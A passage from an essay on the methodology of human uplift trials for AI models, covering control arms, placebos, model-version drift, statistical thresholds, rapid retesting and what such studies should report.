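Replaying logged prompts on another model takes only computing time. Jahani and colleagues reran the prompts on both the old and new models at the same time, several weeks after the experiment, so that updates in the meantime wouldn't look like a difference between the models. They also averaged over ten images per prompt to reduce noise. For conversations, replay is only a rough screen, since a different answer would have changed what the person asked next.

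### Training, expectations and the missing placebo

If only the people with the model get training, their gain could come from the training. Giving everyone the same training fixes this, but the study then measures uplift for trained operators. To learn whether practice would have changed a disappointing result, researchers can also randomize the training, giving half of each arm an extra day of practice on similar problems. Since every participant counts in both comparisons, the study can estimate the average effects of training and of the model about as precisely as if it had tested only one of them. Whether training makes the model more useful is another interaction, so estimating it as precisely takes more participants.

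Participants also know whether they have a chatbot. Those who have one may try harder because they expect to do well, while those who don't may become discouraged or work harder to prove a point. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests giving the control arm a placeholder interface with the same layout but no AI. This keeps the benefits of a better-designed interface from being credited to the model, but it isn't a placebo, because participants can still tell that they have no AI.

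A deliberately weak chatbot would be closer to a placebo, but it could give bad advice and push people below the score they would get with a search engine, so the measured uplift might be too large. The second model version is a more useful comparison. If participants can't tell which version they have, both groups should have similar expectations, and the difference in their scores should mostly reflect the models. Graders shouldn't know who had AI, and researchers can ask participants beforehand how much they expect it to help.

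Whether a study should remove the effect of participants' expectations depends on its purpose. An employer buying the tool needs to know the total effect, because its employees' enthusiasm will be part of the result. An estimate of the model's own contribution should exclude the effect of that enthusiasm as far as possible.

### Three guides, and what they leave out

Paskov and colleagues' interviews are the best account of what goes wrong in practice, although only one interviewee worked at an AI company. One expert described planning a cybersecurity study around a model that began refusing more requests after an update. If an update reaches everyone at once, the arms remain comparable, but the study measures the effect of a product that changed partway through. If it reaches only some participants, people in the same arm receive different treatments. The interviewees want developers to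 guarantee fixed versions. Where a developer won't, researchers could send the model the same test prompts every day to detect changes.

If researchers compare each model only with the previous year's tools, the baseline shifts every year, and five successive gains of 20% will each look modest even though together they multiply performance by about 2.5. Keeping one fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, shows the total gain.

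The third recurring problem is that users differ in proficiency. The interviewees suggested screening people for proficiency, balancing it between arms, training everyone, or adjusting for it afterwards. Measuring it beforehand makes all of these easier.

The trial guidelines turn this advice into 33 instructions, such as registering the analysis in advance. Their estimate that interactions need about four times the sample holds only when the interaction is as large as the average effect. Their own example of a study with 10% power implies sixteen times the sample. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies.

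The guidelines and the framework for harmful capability uplift by Vaccaro and colleagues differ on which mistake is worse. The guidelines set a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, to prevent false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 but want a 95% chance of detecting any effect large enough to matter, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the invented study, either standard raises the sample needed to measure the average uplift from about 130 to a little over 200, and meeting both takes about 320. Vaccaro and colleagues' priority is better for a safety decision, but the stricter threshold is reasonable for a claim that a product makes workers faster.

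Vaccaro and colleagues also say that a non-significant result doesn't establish safety. Researchers should decide in advance how large an uplift would be worrying, then check whether the whole interval lies below it. They use a ratio of 5 as an example. Active Site's trial, whose interval ended at 2.62, ruled out a worrying effect if the limit is 5, but not if it is 2. A limit of 5 would be useless for experts who already succeed half the time, because their success rate can at most double.

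All three guides require a study to specify its participants, comparison and model version, but they are weaker on attribution. Neither the interviewees' solutions nor the 33 guidelines include a model-alone arm, so a study could follow all of them and still be unable to detect synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues require that arm, but their list of conditions to vary includes familiarity with the model and omits skill at the task. Combining their three arms with the guidelines' measures of skill would cover most of the design above, except the second model version and the replay of prompts.

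### Are the results out of date on publication?

Uplift trial results are often out of date by the time they are published, at least as estimates of what current models add. A large trial can take a year from planning to publication, and by then companies have released several new models. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that researchers can't simply rerun a trial on a new model, as they can a benchmark, because they have to recruit new people.

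A standing set of short tasks would allow much faster tests. With 50 tasks of about an hour each and skilled participants at $200 an hour, each new model would cost about $10,000 to test. All participants would have AI, and researchers would compare the new model with the previous one. This avoids asking people to work without AI, which many now refuse to do. If an older trial measured the previous model's uplift with similar participants and tasks, researchers could add the new model's gain to that uplift.

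The test's weakness is its low precision. If about half the attempts succeed, 50 attempts with each model give a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points on the difference in success rates. The test would detect a large jump but miss a series of small ones, so the researchers should also track the trend over several releases. They would need to keep the tasks secret so that companies can't train on them, and avoid giving anyone the same task twice.

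Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a threshold. There isn't enough data for this yet, since their table of past evaluations contains nine uplift ratios spread over four kinds of task. Their formula also has no term for the operator, so it would predict the same uplift for a student and a virologist.

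The most practical plan is to rerun the model-alone arm and the logged prompts for every release, and to run the 50-task test with people a few times a year. The plan includes the test with people even when the other scores haven't moved, because scores without people can be misleading in either direction. In ChatBench, a 32-point gap between two models working alone shrank to about six points when people used them. A large trial with a control arm is worth running when an important decision depends on the result.

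### What to report

When reports omit details, readers may not be able to explain why two results for the same model differ. Vaccaro and colleagues list two uplift ratios for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, 2.1 from Anthropic's report on the model and 1.5 from a later report. The difference could come from the participants, the marking or chance, and readers can't tell which without sample sizes.

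An uplift study should report:

- who the operators were, including their solo scores, experience with AI, training, and how many people declined or dropped out
- what the control arm could use, and how the researchers prevented cheating
- the exact model version, tools and safeguards, and any changes during the study
- the number of attempts and successes in every arm at each skill level, as well as any ratio
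- the model-alone score, with its prompt, time limit, computing budget and number of runs
- the uplift for each group and the interaction, with intervals, even if they are wide
- the logged prompts, or who may inspect them if they are dangerous to publish
- one sentence stating the result with its limits, for example: "Access to this model raised novices' success on two-hour bird-count analyses from 5% to 20%, compared with internet access only."

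A single showcased result needs a shorter list, which could accompany the interaction cards that mathematicians have proposed:

- how many problems and attempts there were, and what they all cost, including the failures
- who chose the problem, and why
- every suggestion, correction and edit that a person made, with the full log
- how anyone recognised the successful output, and whether that took an expert
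- what happened when the same model tried without the person, or a statement that nobody has tried it
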